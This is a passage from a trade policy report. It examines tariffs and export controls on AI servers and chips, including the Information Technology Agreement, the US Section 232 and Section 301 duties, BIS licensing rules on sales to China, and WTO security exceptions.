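An extra $25 of output for every dollar of duty is a very large return. The estimate may be right if computers and robots raise productivity as much as ITIF believes, but the trade studies cannot confirm it because they measured imports, exports and prices. ITIF also campaigns for the agreement, and industry helped pay for the study and choose the products. Before the 2015 expansion, industry forecast that it would add $190 billion a year to world output and create up to 60,000 American jobs. ITIF also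 forecasts almost 60,000 American jobs from an ITA-3.

WTO economists project that AI will raise incomes in lower-income economies by 8 per cent by 2040 if they fail to catch up technologically, and by 15 per cent if they close half of the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely. Cheaper hardware might help them do that, but the projection does not estimate how much of the difference would come from joining the ITA.

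### Where duties remain

Governments that would gain most from cheaper equipment are often outside the ITA. Only 5 per cent of low-income WTO members have joined. Chochua and Iodice find that between 2012 and 2019, countries outside the ITA's expansion charged average duties of roughly 5 to 9 per cent on the products it covers and on similar goods, while participants' averages were about 2.5 per cent or less.

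The higher duties that low-income countries charge on raw materials for AI hardware matter less than they seem to, because a country without chip factories buys little refined gallium. Its universities and telephone companies buy servers, network equipment and batteries, so a government reviewing its tariff should start with the duties on those goods.

### The case against joining

A hypothetical country imports $200 million of servers and network equipment a year and collects $10 million from a 5 per cent duty. If it joins the ITA and suppliers pass on the whole cut, buyers save that $10 million and the treasury loses it. If imports then grow by 10 per cent, buyers gain about $0.5 million more, because the extra $20 million of equipment is worth slightly more to them than it costs. If suppliers instead respond to the cut by raising their prices 1 per cent, roughly $2 million of the saving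 goes abroad.

The immediate effect of removing the duty is mostly a transfer from the treasury to computer buyers. To recover $10 million of lost duty through taxes, a government that collects 15 per cent of national output would need output to grow by about $67 million, or nearly $7 for each dollar lost. ITIF estimates less growth per dollar than that for Thailand and Viet Nam. Of the 21 individual countries it studied, five would recover less than half of the lost revenue after ten years. Viet Nam would recover the smallest share, but it has applied to join the expansion.

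The other main objection is that local manufacturers lose protection. A duty on finished servers or phones gives domestic assemblers a price advantage at home, and a participant gives that up without any safeguard. The panel rulings against India broaden the commitment, because under them a zero duty can cover products that did not exist when the government agreed to it.

India is the largest economy to have made this choice. It was a founding participant in the ITA, later put duties on mobile phones, and stayed out of the expansion. In ITIF's model, an ITA-3 would raise India's output by 2.5 per cent, the largest percentage gain of any country, but the record of past trade is less encouraging. India belongs to the group of active signatories whose exports of ITA products did not rise in absolute terms after they joined. That group also includes the United States and Japan, so the group's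 average is weak evidence about India in particular.

ITIF replies that most of the benefit comes from using technology, since far more companies buy computers than make them, and that duties on components make local manufacturers less competitive. The export growth of the late joiners supports the claim about components. It is weaker evidence against admitting components duty-free and taxing only the finished server, a combination the ITA rules out.

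Such a government can at least bargain for a longer transition period. Countries that joined the ITA after 1997 negotiated their own periods, mostly of up to three years, and the seven-year periods in the expansion are a precedent for requesting longer ones. Viet Nam and Panama can raise this now, while drafting their schedules.

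## Handling security tariffs and export controls

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 per cent duty on some AI servers and circuit boards, despite committing in its WTO schedule to admit them duty-free. President Trump imposed the duty under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. His government also uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have the chips in this equipment. Neither practice looks likely to stop soon, so an agreement on AI hardware would have to work alongside both.

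### Who pays the 25 per cent

The duty is limited to products under three tariff codes, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, according to Livingston's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. The ITA covers all three codes, which include complete servers and accelerator boards. Within these codes, the duty applies only to products that contain a chip in one of two performance bands.

US rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. As Gomsa (2026) explains, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. The tariff covers chips that score from 14,000 to 17,500 or from 20,800 to 21,100, with a separate range of memory speeds for each band. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, and Digital Policy Alert's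 *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists both as covered. The newer chips in a GB300 NVL72 cabinet score too high for either band, so the duty does not apply to the cabinet.

The tariff makes more sense as a charge on sales to China than as protection for American chip factories, because a protective tariff would hardly skip the newest imports. The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS now judges each application separately and requires testing in the United States before shipment. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers therefore enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent duty that is not refunded when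 they leave. ITIF likewise describes the duty as one on chips for re-export to China.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money at import. WTO law, by contrast, generally lets a member tax its exports but does not let it charge an import duty above the bound rate.

Almost all American buyers are exempt from the duty. According to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump exempted imports for data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and let the Commerce Secretary add other uses. The data-centre exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association whose members include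 Google and Meta.

Suppose a server with eight H200 chips has a customs value of $300,000. The ordinary duty is zero, and the Section 232 duty depends on where the server goes.

| Destination | Section 232 duty |
|---|---|
| US data centre above 100 megawatts | $0 |
| US university, for research | $0 |
| Company's 20-megawatt US data centre, if no other exemption applies | $75,000 |
| China, after entering the United States for testing | $75,000 |

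Since 24 July, the United States has charged a 10 per cent duty on certain Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a law against foreign trade practices the US considers unfair (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty*, 2026). If that duty applied to the server, it would add another $30,000 to the bill.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026, largely without paying the Section 232 duty. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the performance bands that define which chips the duty covers must also explain some of the duty-free imports, since a server with newer chips falls outside them and does not need an exemption.

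### The wider tariff under discussion

The Commerce Secretary had until 1 July to update Trump on data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to change the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department had not published the update by 27 August. In late October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review.

The proclamation also describes a second phase that would combine a "significant" duty on semiconductors generally with relief for companies that invest in US production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has confirmed he wants such a tariff, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reports that the tariff might also cover servers, laptops and games consoles, and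 that the data-centre exemption might end. In late August officials were considering introducing the tariff in stages but had not settled the rates, according to 정승필 (2026), *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*.

The administration argues that the United States depends too heavily on foreign semiconductors. The country uses roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Radar, missile guidance, power grids and telephone networks all rely on chips, so an interruption in foreign supply could weaken both the armed forces and the economy.

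ITIF accepts that the United States makes too few chips but opposes broader tariffs. It prefers tax relief for new factories, faster permits, and investment in research and training. CCIA estimates that a 25 per cent duty on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres. It also estimates that the duty would put at risk $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031, along with 474,000 jobs.

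CCIA's members would pay much of that tax. CCIA's headline figure, which is the investment at risk divided by five years, is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because some projects would go ahead at a higher price and a wider tariff would bring some chip production to the United States. A weakness in the administration's case is that the present duty exempts the largest American buyers, so it gives them no reason to choose American chips. A tariff high enough to change their choice would also make data centres more expensive.

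### The November proposals

On 25 November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) determined under Section 301 that 14 economies had policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity and burdened US commerce (USTR 2026). It proposed duties of up to 35 per cent on Vietnamese goods, 25 per cent on Indian goods, 20 per cent on Chinese goods and 15 per cent on goods from the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None of these duties is in effect, and comments close on 5 January 2027.

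The draft Section 301 tariffs on Taiwan exclude most computing hardware, including servers, circuit boards, network equipment and chips, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). The Korean notice also excludes semiconductors and IT devices, as 안 (2026) reports in Electronic Times. But Taiwanese power supplies, fans and batteries shipped separately are excluded only if they are for civil aircraft. A US factory that imported $10,000 of Taiwanese power supplies and fans to assemble a server would owe $1,500, although the ITA and its expansion bind the duty on both at zero.

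According to EY (2025), chips from China already face a 50 per cent Section 301 duty, and an additional Section 301 duty, currently set at zero, is due to rise in June 2027. In 2020 a WTO panel found that earlier Section 301 duties on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case.

Most AI servers can still enter the United States duty-free, but only because the US government has so far chosen to exempt them. A binding commitment to zero tariffs was meant to remove that kind of uncertainty.

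### Has the United States left the ITA?

After Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, some commentators wrote that the United States had left the agreement. The Diplomat's *What the US Exit From the Information Technology Agreement Means for America* calls this exit a "de facto withdrawal" and notes that servers and semiconductors were exempt from the tariffs within days.

The United States has broken some of its ITA commitments without leaving the ITA Committee. According to the WTO, it was still giving the Committee technical papers on how to classify disputed products in November 2026. Leaving the Committee would not free it from those commitments, because its zero duties are part of its WTO schedule. To withdraw the zero duties lawfully, it would have to negotiate with the main exporters and either offer compensation or let those exporters withdraw concessions of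 similar value.

### Controls on selling

The United States introduced its current controls on AI chips in October 2022 and widened them a year later. The aim was to stop China from buying or making advanced chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are shipped. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applies, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

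Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exclusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lutnick judged chips sent to the five countries more likely than usual to be diverted, Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

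All five except Brazil have joined the ITA. A Thai data centre can still import Nvidia chips duty-free, but its supplier may now need a US export licence.

China restricts exports too. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals that ITIF wants to add to the ITA. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. A tariff agreement would have little effect on the proposed controls, since they mainly concern know-how and software.

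Many other governments limit trade in these goods. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* counts 130 quantitative restrictions, meaning bans, quotas and licensing requirements, on AI-enabling goods in 2012 and nearly 500 in 2024. About 43 per cent of the 2024 restrictions, or some 210, applied to exports. The count does not measure how much trade the restrictions stop, since a minor licensing rule counts the same as a ban on the best chips.

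### What WTO law allows

Article II of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids a duty above the bound rate, so a 25 per cent duty on servers breaks it if the bound rate is zero. Article XI forbids most bans and restrictions on exports, including those a government applies through licences, but it permits export taxes. Article XXI allows a member to breach either article by taking an action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, military supply, or a war or other emergency in international relations.

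The United States has long maintained that only the member concerned can judge whether it meets these conditions, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. The member decides what its security requires, the panel said, provided that it acts in good faith and the measure has a plausible link to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency.

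In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its Section 232 duties on steel and aluminium. They found that worldwide overcapacity in those metals was not an emergency comparable to war. The United States appealed the rulings.

On that reasoning, a chip tariff justified by dependence on imports would probably fail. Export controls have a better chance, because the exception for military supply covers ordinary goods sold "directly or indirectly" for a military establishment and does not require an emergency. A government would still have to explain why the exception applies to a chip bought by a hospital or a games company.

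In December 2022 China opened a WTO dispute (DS615) over the American chip controls, arguing among other things that they broke Article XI. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement, and by 2025 China had not taken the case to a panel. Even if a panel ruled for China, the result would be another appeal that could not be heard, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members.

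### Computers and controls in 1996

Free trade in computers has coexisted with export controls before. In 1996, the year of the ITA, 33 governments set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses, including fast computers. Each government still made its own licensing decisions. That year the United States also let civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, import computers below a set speed without a licence. It raised the limit several times as ordinary computers caught up.

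Those controls applied to a few very fast machines, while most of the trade the ITA covered was in personal computers, telephones and common chips. Today the controlled chips are among the industry's most valuable products, and data centres buy them by the hundred thousand. US controls begin to apply in full at a performance score of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's.

China belonged to neither the WTO nor the ITA in 1996, but it is now a leading participant in the ITA and the main target of export controls. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot easily agree on such controls because decisions require consensus and Russia is a member. The United States therefore acts largely alone or persuades allies one at a time. It also controls remote use of chips, so a country's access to them can depend on who rents its data centres.

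The 1996 agreement is a limited precedent. Zero duties can survive alongside export controls, but they are worth less to a country that cannot be sure of getting an export licence.

### Do controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls argue that the most capable models could help with hacking or weapons design, and that computing power limits who can train them. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as closing a gap, since a Chinese company gains much the same capability from a rented chip in Malaysia as from one shipped to Shanghai. There is some evidence that this access matters. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

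Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025, pointing out that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, and a falling share does not prove that Chinese chips have caught up. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls, but the controls probably strengthened that policy by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided.

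Both arguments can be right, because the delay comes first and the stronger competitor emerges later. The value of the delay depends on how quickly AI becomes militarily decisive, a question trade negotiators cannot settle. Negotiators can expect both governments to keep restricting this trade as long as the two disagree about the answer.

### Options for a designer

The simplest choice is a carve-out stating that the agreement does not limit export controls. It would reassure Washington but change little, since Article XXI already applies to commitments in WTO schedules. The wording matters more, because a clause protecting all "security measures" would also appear to endorse tariffs like the one of January 2026. The clause should therefore mention only exports.

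Participants could go further and require any government that imposes a security duty on a listed product to offer equivalent access for other goods, or let its partners withdraw concessions of the same value. WTO rules on emergency "safeguard" tariffs include a similar requirement. The United States would probably refuse, but the others could adopt the rule among themselves. Because the rule goes beyond tariff cuts, they would need a separate agreement, and the e-commerce agreement shows how hard it is to bring one into the WTO's legal framework.

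An agreement among allies only would fit American policy best. The United States is already negotiating over chips with individual partners, and its proposed Section 301 rates reflect earlier deals with the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. But ITA participants have already promised zero duties on chips and computers to every WTO member. They could give allies an advantage only by raising duties on everyone else, which would break both those promises and the MFN rule. The GATT permits preferences within a free-trade agreement, but such an agreement must cover substantially all trade between its members, not just one industry. Allies could instead promise one another faster export licences. MFN treatment applies to export rules too, so they would have to rely on the security exception. But faster licences would at least address the obstacle their companies now face.

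The remaining option is to limit export restrictions through WTO rules. A ban on restrictions would appeal to neither Washington nor Beijing, but a duty to give notice might. The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture already requires most members that restrict food exports to give advance notice where practicable and to consult importing countries that ask. A similar rule for AI hardware could set deadlines for licence decisions and protect orders already placed. BIS's November rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licences. Advance notice would have helped data-centre operators in Thailand and Malaysia plan, but it would also have given Chinese customers time to stockpile chips. Washington is therefore more likely to accept deadlines and protection for existing orders than a long notice period.

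These rules would be most useful for the products that an AI list would add. The main American export controls apply to advanced chips and chip-making machines, which the ITA and its expansion already cover, while China controls exports of several raw materials that they leave out. A country that agreed to admit gallium duty-free would gain little if China then refused to license the shipment, so importing countries have good reason to ask China for a commitment on licences in return for adding gallium to the list.
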